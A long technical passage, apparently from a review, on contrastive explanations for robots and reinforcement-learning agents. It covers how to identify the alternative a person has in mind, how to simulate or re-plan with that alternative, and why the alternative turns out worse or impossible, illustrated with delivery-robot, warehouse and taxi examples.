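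The second-best plan may be almost identical to the best one. It might be the same trip through A but on the other side of the corridor, a difference the person is unlikely to care about. A behaviour tree may not score its options, in which case it has no second-best option. The nearest equivalent is the next branch it would have tried.

### Covering every valid foil

If the question doesn't state a foil, Winikoff's method finds every valid foil, rather than relying on a guess about which one the person has in mind, and works out the contrastive explanation for each. It then takes the union of these explanations, keeping any reason that appears in at least one of them.

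A valid foil is something the agent could have done in place of the fact. Checking this directly would mean searching through the possible runs of the agent, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the goal-plan tree. An action F is a valid foil for X if both of these are true:

- X and F lie below the same "choose one" goal.
- X and F are each a possible first action of the branch they belong to below that goal.

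When the coffee agent takes its own staff card, the valid foils are the other ways it could have started: taking a colleague's card, going to Ann's office or going to the shop.

Because the contrast with the shop removes nothing from the full explanation, the union removes nothing either, and the person gets all six factors. This guards against leaving out what they wanted to know, but it loses the brevity that the contrast was meant to provide. The method works better further down a tree, where all the valid foils share the goals higher up, so the filter can always remove those goals.

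The test also rules out asking why the agent went to the kitchen rather than the shop. Going to the kitchen has no valid foil because it is never the first action of a branch; the agent has already taken a card by then. But somebody who was out of the room when the agent took the card might well ask that question.

### Predicting what the person would have chosen

Buçinca and colleagues predict the foil with a second model, trained on people's choices. In their task, people pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62 and retired, gets little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She likes group activities and being indoors. The AI recommends pilates.

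For each exercise, the program first works out how well it fits the character in several respects, including intensity, goals and preferences. It then multiplies each of these by a weight and adds up the results:

score of an exercise = sum of (weight × fit) over all respects

One set of weights comes from the choices of a kinesiology expert, and the AI's correct recommendations are the exercises that score highest with these weights. The other set comes from ordinary people. The researchers had 20 people choose an exercise for each of five characters, without help from AI. Each of the 100 choices showed a preference for one exercise over six others, which gave 600 comparisons. The researchers then used a linear support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of examples, to look for weights that would give the preferred exercise the higher score.

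The foil is the exercise, other than the one the AI recommended, that scores highest under the ordinary people's weights. For Natalie, it is resistance training. The program then switches back to the expert's weights to find the differences that matter. Resistance training may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, and Natalie wants both.

A building manager could do the same for the delivery robot by asking staff which corridor they would have used for various trips. Suppose their answers fit the formula "minutes + 2 × expected collisions", with no weight on privacy. Under this formula, A scores 10.2, B scores 6 and the third corridor scores 12.2, so the predicted foil is B. The robot would then explain why it chose A over B using its own weights, which include privacy. Using the staff's weights here would be a mistake, because B scores better under them.

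The people model for the exercises was only moderately accurate. It got 69% of the comparisons right on choices left out of its training data, compared with 50% for guessing. Each comparison was between two exercises, and picking the right foil out of seven is harder.

One reason is that people disagree about which exercise to choose. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much the choices varied for each character on a scale from 0, where everybody picks the same exercise, to 1, where the choices are evenly spread. The average was 0.51. A single model of the average person can do little to account for this disagreement, and they suggest that models of individual people might work better. Their interface presents the foil as what "many people" would choose, which accurately reflects its source.

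Their system also explains its recommendation to everybody, including those who would have picked pilates anyway. A robot that waits for a question has more evidence about which alternative the person has in mind. Somebody who asks why it went through A probably expected something else, and the way they ask may narrow down the alternatives further.

### How people guess

People have to guess unstated foils all the time, and Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how they do it. They wrote 15 short stories, made up of five scenarios with three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The question could mean any of three things:

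- Why did Sally open it, rather than Frank?
- Why did Sally open it, rather than leave it closed?
- Why did Sally open it, rather than turn on the air conditioning?

The researchers divided 200 people into four groups of about 50. One group chose what the questioner had meant. The other three groups never saw the question and judged the three alternatives directly (Frank opens the window, Sally doesn't open it, Sally turns on the air conditioning). One chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another learned what she did and chose the alternative closest to it, and the last chose what could have happened instead.

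The researchers then compared the percentage of people who chose each option in each group. This table shows how closely the other groups' answers matched the first group's reading of the question:

| Judgement | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 |

The researchers predicted individual choices less well by using the answers about what could happen next than by treating all three options as equally likely.

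Learning what happened can change which alternatives seem relevant. In one version of the story, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before anyone acts, one might expect Frank to do something, or Sally to do nothing. After Sally opens the window, she seems to want the room cooler too, and the obvious question is why she didn't use the air conditioning.

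This result suggests that anyone predicting the foil from what people would have chosen in advance, as the exercise program does, should probably also consider what the robot actually did. If the robot has just driven past the entrance to B, for example, the foil is more likely to be B than refusing the job. The result is also some evidence against relying on closeness alone, and so against using the robot's second choice as the foil.

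But the experiment only tested listeners. No real questioner had a foil in mind, so we don't know how often the listeners would have been correct. They also had only three options, and the researchers told them to assume that the questioner knew as much about the situation as they did. A person in an office usually knows less than the robot about some things, such as the forecast for corridor B, and more about others. And because the questions were in writing, participants couldn't hear which word the questioner stressed, which makes a question like "Why did *Sally* open the window?" much easier to interpret.

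Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, with 50 tries per story. Llama-3.1-70B's most common answer matched the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 stories. GPT-5.2's matched in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5, the number expected from guessing.

The better models still did badly at reproducing how divided people were. On a measure called cross-entropy, where lower is better, Llama scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75. Giving each option a third of the answers, regardless of the story, would score 1.10. A model does worse than that only if it is too confident in answers that many people didn't give. All four models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. But a robot that uses a language model to guess the foil should at least keep the second most likely foil as a candidate, and ask the person when both seem plausible.

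### When the guess is wrong

In Winikoff's pancake example, the foil (the alternative used for comparison) didn't match the question. The robot explained why it flipped the pancake rather than throwing it, so it mentioned only that it had a spatula and left out that the first side was ready.

Most people who watch a robot flip a pancake are probably not wondering why it didn't throw it. If the timing puzzles them, they are asking one of the rarer questions in the taxonomy of Krarup and colleagues, where the three forms that involve times made up only 14 of the 151 questions. Such questions are easy to overlook, especially with a goal-plan tree, where "not yet" can be a foil only if somebody has included waiting as an action. Taking the union over all valid foils wouldn't necessarily help. If the only other option in the tree was to throw the pancake, the union would still leave out the fact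 that explains the timing.

The median answer for this scenario was 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the full explanation) to 5 (strongly prefer the contrastive one). The median was 4 for another scenario, in which the same robot had mixed the ingredients by hand and the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I do not have a mixer." Almost anyone would compare mixing by hand with using a mixer, so this explanation probably answered the question people had. Winikoff considers the mismatched foil a plausible reason for the pancake result, though the experiment didn't ask participants which alternative they had in mind.

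The spatula explanation also didn't mention throwing, so a participant who read it couldn't tell that the system had answered a different question. They could only conclude that the robot flips pancakes whenever it has a spatula. Saying "I used the spatula instead of throwing the pancake" would have made the misunderstanding obvious.

A robot can name the foil in its explanation and still pick the wrong one. The search-and-rescue drone named charging the battery, which a waiting responder is very unlikely to have had in mind. But because the drone named it, the responder can reply, "No, I meant instead of guiding me."

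## Working out what would have happened after a different action

Once the robot has identified the alternative the person has in mind, it has to work out what would have happened if it had chosen that alternative. This section covers robots that choose actions using a Markov decision process (MDP) or a learned policy. These robots often have no stored plan to compare with another plan, but they usually have an estimate of how well things will go from each state.

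The simplest procedure is to force the foil once, let the robot follow its usual policy afterwards, and compare the total rewards. The standard measure is the **Q-value**, written Q(s, a), which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. To compare X with Y, the program subtracts Q(s, Y) from Q(s, X). Many methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, already estimate Q-values for every action, so this comparison takes almost no extra computation.

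### East or south

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) works through an example of a robot on a map of 25 squares. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. At square 10 it can go east to square 11 or south to square 15. It goes east, and somebody asks why it didn't go south.

The expected distance to the destination is 5.555 steps from grid 11, 9.999 from grid 15 and 6.666 from grid 10 itself. This gives:

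- East: 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67
- South: 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

Going south therefore takes about four more steps. Both figures exclude the move itself, which would add one step to each without changing the difference.

The answer depends partly on what happens when the robot tries to go south and gets stuck, which the person asking probably wouldn't guess. The usual policy then takes over and sends the robot east, so in one case out of ten it never goes south under the "south" option. If the robot kept trying until it reached grid 15, the difference would be about 4.4 steps.

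This robot also can't turn round. The figure of 9.999 corresponds to nine moves from grid 15 by a different route. If the model allowed the robot to go back through grid 10, the trip would take only seven moves, and going south would add about two steps instead of four.

### Critical states, constrictiveness and responsibility

Explaining every move on a long route would be tedious, so Chen and colleagues look for **critical states**, where the choice of action matters. A state is critical if the values of its best and worst actions differ by more than a user-set threshold. With a threshold of zero, the critical states on this map are grids 5, 7, 10, 12 and 14. At grid 10 the difference is 4.

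They also measure **constrictiveness**, or how far an action limits the robot's later choices. The program follows the routes that could come after the action and adds up the actions available at the critical states along the way. Going east from grid 10 leaves four of these and going south leaves two, so going east is more flexible. (Confusingly, a higher constrictiveness score means that the action is less constrictive.)

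This probably doesn't measure anything people would call flexibility. The two options after going south are both at grid 14, where north leads towards the destination and west leads to a dead end. A state counts as critical because the wrong choice there has serious consequences, so a route with many critical states also has many chances to go wrong.

The third measure, **responsibility**, is the value of an action minus the lowest value available in the same state. South scores 9.67 − 5.67 = 4, and east scores 0. Because these values are distances, the worse action gets the higher score. With rewards, the better action would, so a program that looks for reasons among the high scores needs to be told whether the values are distances or rewards. The measure also doesn't depend on the foil. That makes no difference at grid 10, which has only two actions, but at a junction with three exits the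 person might be asking about the exit with the middle value.

The program's output for this choice is "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." The sentence doesn't mention south or the difference of about four steps. None of the example sentences that Chen and colleagues give names a foil, although the calculation provides enough information to produce "Going south would have taken about four steps longer."

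### Playing out the alternative

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) objects that somebody who suggests another action already knows its immediate result. For example, a person who asks about going south knows that the robot would then be further south. They may not know what would happen later, which a program can show them by simulating the steps that follow the alternative action.

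In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) work out what would have happened if an agent driving a car on a simulated highway had chosen a different action. Their program forces the agent's second-best action once, then lets the policy drive for a few more steps. A red rectangle splits off from the real car to show where the car would have gone. They chose a length of seven steps for their studies. With too few steps, the consequences don't have time to appear, and with too many, the outcome depends increasingly on later decisions. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the viewer still has to work out why the agent preferred one path to the other.

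*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the action that the user expected and adds some of the missing reasons. While the agent learns, extra models learn how strongly each source of reward or penalty affects its estimates. The program then compares these influences along the agent's path and the path the user expected. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted only six works that compare whole sequences in this way.

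A program can also force a deviation at every step of a path. *Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) forbids the original action at each state in turn, makes the agent take a different one, and lets the policy choose the remaining actions. The tests used two simulated tasks, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. For the path that the paper's own ranking method picked, every deviation slowed the swing-up or lowered the landing's reward.

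This is evidence that the path was good, but not that the agent usually chooses well. The paths came from all of the agent's training, good and bad, and F and colleagues selected the one with the best outcome from the top of their ranking. When they used an older ranking method, some deviations turned out better than the original path. They treat this as a failure to pick an optimal path to explain. But if someone asks why the robot did X rather than Y, the most useful result of the calculation may be that Y would have been better.

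### Foils that last several steps

Forcing a single action can fail to answer the person's question. Suppose the delivery robot makes a new decision every 15 seconds, and somebody asks why it went through corridor A rather than B. Forcing it to enter B once puts it 15 seconds into the corridor. Finishing the trip through B would lose it about another 14 points, while going back and taking A would lose it little more than 13, so the policy turns the robot round. The explanation is then "If I had entered B, I would have come out again and arrived half a minute later." This prediction is correct, but the person wanted to know what would have happened if the robot had gone all the way through B.

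van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed a method for longer foils. Their example is an agent that has to cross a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

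The method turns this question into a temporary change in what the agent values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the value the agent learned, Q_I is the extra value of doing what the user suggested, and Q_f is their sum, which the agent acts on in the simulation. Q_I should make the agent choose "right" over its usual action until it reaches a wall, and "up" from then on.

To learn Q_I, the program simulates the agent from its current state s_t and gives it a reward whenever it takes the foil action a_f:

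R_I(s_i, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) × w(s_i, s_t) × [R(s_i, a_f) − R(s_i, a_t)] × (1 + ε)

Here s_i is the simulated state, a_t is the agent's usual action there, and ε is a small positive number that gives the foil a margin over a_t. The discount factor λ_f controls how far ahead the agent looks when it follows the suggestion, and λ is the agent's original discount factor. If λ_f is 0, the agent takes the suggested action at every step near the start. If λ_f is close to 1, the agent may first take other actions if they let it follow the suggestion more often later.

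The terms in the square bracket seem to be in the wrong order for ordinary rewards. If the usual action earns −1 and the foil earns −5, the bracket is −4, which would discourage the foil. Swapping them gives +4, the bonus that the method needs.

The weight w makes the suggestion fade as the agent gets further from where it started:

w(s_i, s_t) = exp(−(d / σ)²)

When the distance d between the two states is σ, the weight is 0.37. At 2σ it is 0.02, and at 3σ it is practically zero, so the agent is back to its usual policy. σ therefore determines how long the foil lasts. With a small σ, the delivery robot would still turn round soon after entering B.

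The agent's own values remain in the sum, so the agent can depart from the user's suggestion if following it would be bad enough. Van der Waa and colleagues see this as an advantage over forcing every move, because the simulation still shows how this particular agent would behave. But when the agent departs, the explanation describes a route the user didn't ask about, so it should at least show where the departure would have happened.

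The program next simulates the usual policy and the foil policy, using the MDP's transition probabilities to pick the most probable next state at each step. If nobody has specified these probabilities, a separate model can learn them. Classifiers translate the resulting coordinates into concepts people understand, such as "next to a forest", and into outcomes such as "in a trap" or "at the goal".

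Finally, the program removes whatever the two lists have in common. Suppose the usual route passes a forest and reaches the goal, while the foil passes the same forest and ends in a trap. Subtracting the foil's list from the usual one leaves "at the goal". The opposite subtraction leaves the trap, which an answer by consequence must also mention. Van der Waa and colleagues offer a longer explanation that includes both results.

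### Letting a language model set up the foil

People can describe a foil without listing a series of moves. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate questions about an agent that controls the pumps for four connected water tanks. The foil can be an action held for a period, a different style of behaviour, or an entirely different controller, such as a simple on-off switch, for which the language model writes the code. The program then simulates the result.

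For a style such as "more conservative", the language model picks a number α and applies this formula:

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

If the last pump voltage was 4 and the agent selects 8, an α of 0.5 gives 6. Values of α above 1 produce more aggressive behaviour. With GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7% of questions to the right type of explanation, but this doesn't show that it interpreted "conservative" as people meant it. An operator worried about a tank overflowing might think it conservative to shut off the pump immediately, which the formula would prevent.

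When other agents are present, a simulation also has to let them react. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a driving simulator. The model can use the command "whatif" to make a vehicle do a different manoeuvre, or "remove" to take a vehicle off the road. The simulator then generates what happens next, and the model can run up to ten rounds of tests before it writes its final explanation.

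In one scenario, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. DeepSeek-V3 gave an answer by consequence, which was that staying in the lane would have forced the car to slow down significantly because another car was merging. DeepSeek-R1 gave something closer to an answer by condition. It tested the scenario without the other car, and the lane change was no longer necessary.

Using the simulator raised correctness scores for the five language models by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale, with standard errors of around 0.3. Another language model gave these scores, and Gyevnár and colleagues also used them to help pick the best explanation from each series of rounds, so the results probably make the method look better than it is. The choice of tests was also a weak point. For example, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle late in the process and then based its whole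 explanation on that test. All five models are now old, and newer ones may choose better tests.

### What the agent learned to expect

A simulation shows what would happen after a different action, which may differ from what the agent has learned to expect. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) gives the example of a blackjack-playing agent that learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The agent stops taking cards too early because it overestimates its chance of going bust. Simulating the game with a fair supply of cards wouldn't reveal this mistaken belief, so it wouldn't explain why the agent stops early.

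Values alone don't show what an agent expects to happen after an action. In a small MDP that Yau and colleagues use as a proof, the first action leads to either an upper or a lower state. In both states, one action earns a reward of 2 and the other earns 1. The best total is 2 either way, so someone who sees only that value can't tell which path the agent expects to take.

Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover an agent's intended outcomes after ordinary training, but their example supports a narrower claim. Someone who has the full table of values and knows where each action leads could trace the best route from either state. They couldn't recover the experience that produced those values, and that experience caused the blackjack player's mistake.

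Their solution is to record the expected future during training, in a **belief map**. For each state and action, the map H holds the number of times the agent expects to reach every other combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Whenever training updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1 at (s, a) + γ × H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. This is the usual update for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, except that it counts a visit instead of adding a reward.

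If H and Q both start at zero, and the reward depends only on the state and action, then multiplying each expected visit count in H by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. This holds at the start because both are zero, and each update preserves it. The map of expected visits is therefore always consistent with the values the agent uses to choose its actions.

The contrastive explanation is H(s, X) − H(s, Y), which shows where the agent expects to go more often after X than after Y. Yau and colleagues compared a simulated taxi's best and second-best actions in one state and found that they led to different but equally good routes, so there was no reason for the taxi to take one rather than the other. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

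The main drawback is that somebody has to set up the recording before training, so the method can't be used on a robot already in use. The maps also get large. A complete set for the taxi game, which has 500 states and six actions, would have nine million entries. Neural networks can approximate the maps for bigger problems, but they normally start from random weights, so the guarantee no longer holds.

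### The most likely future or the average one

Van der Waa and colleagues simulate the most probable path, which may leave out most of what could happen. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* and test an alternative on a taxi that has a one in ten chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. The most probable ten-move trip has no traffic, but only about 35% of ten-move trips avoid it.

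For the delivery robot, an explanation based on the most probable path would leave out the biggest disadvantage of corridor B, which is the risk of collisions. With 0.5 expected collisions per trip, at least half of all trips through B have none. The most probable trip is therefore quick and harmless, and the person would still wonder why the robot didn't go that way.

Averages include the collisions, but a single average over the whole future doesn't show when anything happens. Ruggeri and colleagues split the Q-value up by time step:

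Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + ...

Each O is the expected outcome at one step, which can be a reward or the probability of an event, such as picking up a passenger. The program learns the expected total over the next one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the one after it to get the outcome at each step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) similarly predicts the next N expected rewards for each action and subtracts one action's rewards from the other's.

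In one case, the taxi goes south rather than east. If it goes south, it will most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but it also has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east, it refuels first, but the risk of running out of fuel is similar on both routes, and the eastern route requires more driving and refuelling. Comparing the two Q-values would have shown that south was better, but not that it carried such a high risk of running out of fuel.

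These charts give the probabilities for each step separately, so they don't show which events go together. The reader has to work out that running out of fuel at step 6 and dropping off the passenger at step 7 are alternative endings to the same trip.

### Predictions about places the robot rarely goes

The foil is harder to predict than the fact, because the robot has less experience of actions it doesn't select. Ruggeri and colleagues deal with this by training their predictor on exploratory behaviour, in which the taxi also tries other actions. They then compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones. The average errors were tiny for all actions, but the largest errors were often much worse for the foils:

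| Event | Largest error for selected actions | Largest error for other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary move | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the predictions are accurate for every action, which is fair when errors are averaged. But a person usually asks about one decision, and an error of 0.78 in a probability could make the explanation nonsensical.

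Simulating the future with a learned model of the world also lets errors build up. If a model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets ten states in a row right only about 60% of the time.

The policy may also be unreliable after a forced deviation. Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy can produce nonsensical actions in situations it never visits. If the delivery robot hasn't used corridor B since early in its training, it might drive badly there, and a simulation would correctly predict a collision. The office manager might then conclude that B is too crowded, when the robot only needs more practice there.

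### On average or on this occasion

"If the robot had selected B, it would have arrived five minutes earlier" can describe the average trip or this morning's trip. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats a counterfactual as a claim about a particular occasion, so evaluating one means replaying the same episode with only the decision changed. If a program simulates A with an empty building and B during a fire drill, we learn little about the corridors from the difference in arrival times.

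Working out what would have happened is difficult because the robot doesn't know everything that affected the outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat pushed off course by a hidden current. One might ask where the boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same current. The paper proves that a model trained only on records of what happened can't determine this on its own, however much data it has.

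Records of single trips can't always show what would have happened after a different action. Suppose one action takes a boat to a position U, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one possible world, the other action would also have taken it to U, while in another it would have taken it to 1 − U. The records look the same in both worlds, because each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if the boat ended up at 0.9, the other action would have taken it to 0.9 in the first world and to 0.1 in the second.

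The paper's way out is to assume that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, so that over a short time neither has much influence on the effect of the other. The calculation is then very easy:

outcome of Y = observed outcome of X + predicted outcome of Y − predicted outcome of X

Suppose the delivery robot took 12 minutes through A instead of the predicted 10 because it had to wait two minutes at a door that both routes share. The predicted time for B is 5 minutes, so B would have taken 12 + 5 − 10 = 7 minutes. If a weak battery had instead made the robot take 20% longer on either route, A would still have taken 12 minutes, but B would have taken 6. The formula fails in this case because the delay caused by the battery depends on the route. *Counterfactual World Models* identifies disturbances of this kind, along with sudden contacts, as a limitation.

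On four simulated systems, the model explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes without the correction and 86–96% with it. The method still needs training data that cover the alternative action in similar circumstances, so it doesn't help with foils that the robot never tries.

Predicting only how the outcomes of two actions differ can be easier than predicting everything that will happen. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) show this in *Look Back* for settings where the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) goes further and discards whatever would happen regardless of the action, which suits contrastive explanations well. *WhatIf* (2026), which deals with robots that handle objects, points out that such a model doesn't identify which interactions between objects produced the difference.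 *WhatIf* instead generates the alternatives from a graph that people can inspect.

But an accurate account of what would have happened this morning may not explain the robot's choice. The robot selected corridor A before the trip because it expected 0.5 collisions in corridor B. Even if B turned out to be empty and would have been the better route, someone who wants to know why the robot selected A needs that forecast.

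## Re-planning with the alternative built in, and finding why it is worse

A robot that follows a computed plan can answer "why X rather than Y?" by running its planner again with an extra rule that the plan must include Y. The new plan shows what Y would have led to. Working out why Y is worse is harder, because comparing the two plans only shows how they differ.

Krarup and colleagues set out this procedure in the same paper that sorted people's questions about plans into seven forms. It has five stages:

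1. The person asks a question.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning problem, which gives a restricted version of the problem.
4. The planner solves the restricted problem. The solution is the **hypothetical plan**, or "contrastive plan" in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026).
5. The program shows the person both plans and highlights the differences.

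The person can then ask about the hypothetical plan too. Each question adds another constraint, until the person accepts a plan or gives up.

### Tom and Jerry in the warehouse

The paper's running example is a warehouse with six shelves in a loop. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. The two robots can't be at the same shelf at the same time.

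In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry moves both pallets, which takes 20 units of time. Somebody notices that Tom goes to shelf 6, where pallet 2 is waiting, and asks why Tom doesn't load it. The program then changes the planning problem in two places:

- The action "load pallet" gets an extra effect, has_done_load_pallet(robot, pallet, shelf), which records who loaded what and where.
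- The goal gets an extra condition, has_done_load_pallet(Tom, pallet 2, shelf 6).

The new condition can become true only if Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6, so every plan that reaches the goal must now include that action. The planner stays the same and receives a slightly different problem. The hypothetical plan it produces takes 23.5 units. Tom sets up both shelves, goes back for pallet 2 and takes it to shelf 1, while Jerry waits at shelf 5 for Tom to get out of the way.

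To ban an action, the program adds a condition that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it to be true at the end. In the original plan, for example, Tom drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 after setting up the last shelf, which looks pointless. When the program bans this move, the planner returns the same 23.5-unit plan as before. Tom was making room for Jerry, who couldn't otherwise have delivered pallet 2 to shelf 1.

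### Constraints that the planner meets in the wrong way

The planner searches for an efficient plan that satisfies the constraint, which may not be the plan the person had in mind. If the person asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, then in the hypothetical plan Tom goes to shelf 4 and sets it up, and the original plan then continues. This takes 23 units, three more than the original, but only because of a pointless detour.

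Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter constraint, which tracks the effects of the action and requires them to lead to one of the goals. With this constraint, Tom carries pallet 1 to shelf 4, puts it down, picks it up again and takes it to shelf 6. The plan takes 29 units, and setting up shelf 4 is still useless.

In another example, the person wants to know what would happen if Jerry delivered pallet 2 before pallet 1. The planner satisfies the constraint by giving pallet 1 to Tom.

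If a constraint only requires the delivery robot to enter corridor B, the robot can enter and turn straight round. Forcing that one action on a learned policy has the same weakness, but the problem is easier to fix with a planner because the constraint can require the robot to drive the whole length of B.

### How long re-planning takes

Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems, which involved scheduling astronauts' work, stacking crates and running lifts. The median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every problem. The largest increase and the largest decrease both came from one crate-stacking problem that originally took 245 seconds to plan. One question added 117 seconds, and another reduced the time to almost nothing.

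Four seconds is fine for a conversation, but these figures leave out the questions the planner couldn't answer. It found no plan for 86 of the 840 within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. It failed most often on "why does the plan include this action, rather than not include it?", with no plan for 30 of the 120 questions. This was also the form people used most often in the study of their questions.

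The times also run only until the planner found its first plan, which may be far from the best. If the planner stops early on the foil, the foil will look worse than it is.

Each follow-up question added a constraint, but in a separate test with 30 problems, the planner still found a plan within five minutes for 20 of them after 12 questions in a row.

### Four possible results

Krarup and colleagues distinguish four results: the foil is worse, better, better in some ways and worse in others, or impossible.

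If the foil is worse, the program can show which differences between the plans make it worse. The procedure seems designed for this case, and Tom loading pallet 2 is an example.

The foil can also be better, because planners often stop at a good plan without finding the best one. In the crate-stacking problem that took 245 seconds, re-planning in response to one random question shortened the plan from 256 units of time to 171. A person who asks about a real weakness should have a better chance of improving a plan. Krarup and colleagues recommend admitting that the foil appears better and showing why. In such cases, the robot chose its original plan because its planner had not found the better one.

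When the robot has several objectives, neither plan may be better overall. One might be faster while the other uses less energy. The program can then list the differences between the plans and show how each difference affects the objectives.

The last possibility is that the foil is impossible. Suppose the person asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 when he gets there instead of loading pallet 2. Jerry is already carrying pallet 1. If Tom loads pallet 2, both robots will be carrying pallets with no shelf ready, and neither will be able to set one up. Krarup and colleagues' program reports only that it found no plan. The person can't tell from this what is wrong with their suggestion, or even that it is impossible, since the planner may have run out of time.

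### Telling the person what they didn't know

A person who suggests an impossible foil presumably thinks it would work, so they may be missing a fact about the task. In *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) treat the person's picture of the task as an abstraction of the robot's, with some details left out. The explanation supplies the missing details that matter.

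In *EAGER*, Srivastava gives the example of a robot that says it will change its gripper and then bring a package. A person asks why it doesn't bring the package first. A good answer might be that its current gripper can't hold the package.

The method orders the possible models of the task from least to most detailed. The person's own model must be one in which the foil works. The program searches for the smallest set of facts that would move the person to a model in which the foil fails.

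Here is how this could work for the warehouse, if the person knows none of the three rules:

| Rules the program tells the person | Does loading pallet 2 first still seem possible? |
|---|---|
| Two robots can't be at the same shelf | Yes |
| A robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet | Yes, Tom could put the pallet on a shelf that isn't set up |
| Pallets can only go on shelves that a robot has set up | Yes, Tom could set up a shelf while carrying the pallet |
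| The last two rules together | No |

The explanation needs two rules and can leave out the first, although that rule is true and affects the original plan. If the person already knows that a pallet needs a shelf that is set up, one rule is enough.

The robot can't see what the person knows. The foil rules out every picture in which it would fail, but several may remain. To be safe, the program could tell the person both rules, though it might repeat something obvious.

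A person can also know every rule and still not realise that the foil is impossible, just as a chess player can know the rules and overlook a checkmate. More facts won't help when the difficulty is in the reasoning, so Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) simplify the planning problem to give the person less to work out.

### Drawing the alternative for a motion planner

A warehouse planner chooses actions like "load pallet 2", whereas a motion planner calculates how the robot's body or arm should move. For a motion planner, the foil is a path through space, which is difficult to describe in words. In the experiments in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021), the person gives a few positions along the path, and the program fills in the rest.

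A path drawn like this can easily be impossible for some trivial reason, such as clipping the edge of a table. Rejecting it would miss the point of the question, so the program first looks for a similar path that works. It minimises

cost of the path + α × (squared distance from the drawn path, added up over all time steps)

while respecting the robot's constraints. The number α sets how closely the new path should follow the drawn one.

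In one test, a person asked why a simulated robot reaching for a handle didn't approach it from the front. The path the person drew made the robot bump into an object behind it. The program found a similar path without the collision, asked whether the person meant this one, and explained that the robot's original path had a lower cost.

That answer would be more helpful if it explained the cost function. In this test, the cost was the sum of the squared movements between consecutive time steps, so the frontal approach required more movement. Without this explanation, a person learns only that the robot's path scored better by some measure.

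If the alternative is no worse than the robot's path, the program's answer is that the planner would have needed a starting path closer to the alternative. This planner starts from a rough path and improves it step by step, so it can get stuck on a path that no small change would improve. This answer by condition is useful to a developer, but it leaves out that the person's path was at least as good as the robot's, which most people would want to know.

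Brandão and colleagues also tested a planner that keeps improving its path until time runs out. It had ten seconds to plan a route to a shelf, and the question was why the robot didn't go round the left of the table. The program ran the planner for longer and got a path like the suggested one after about 30 seconds. Its explanation was that the planner would have found this path with a 30-second limit.

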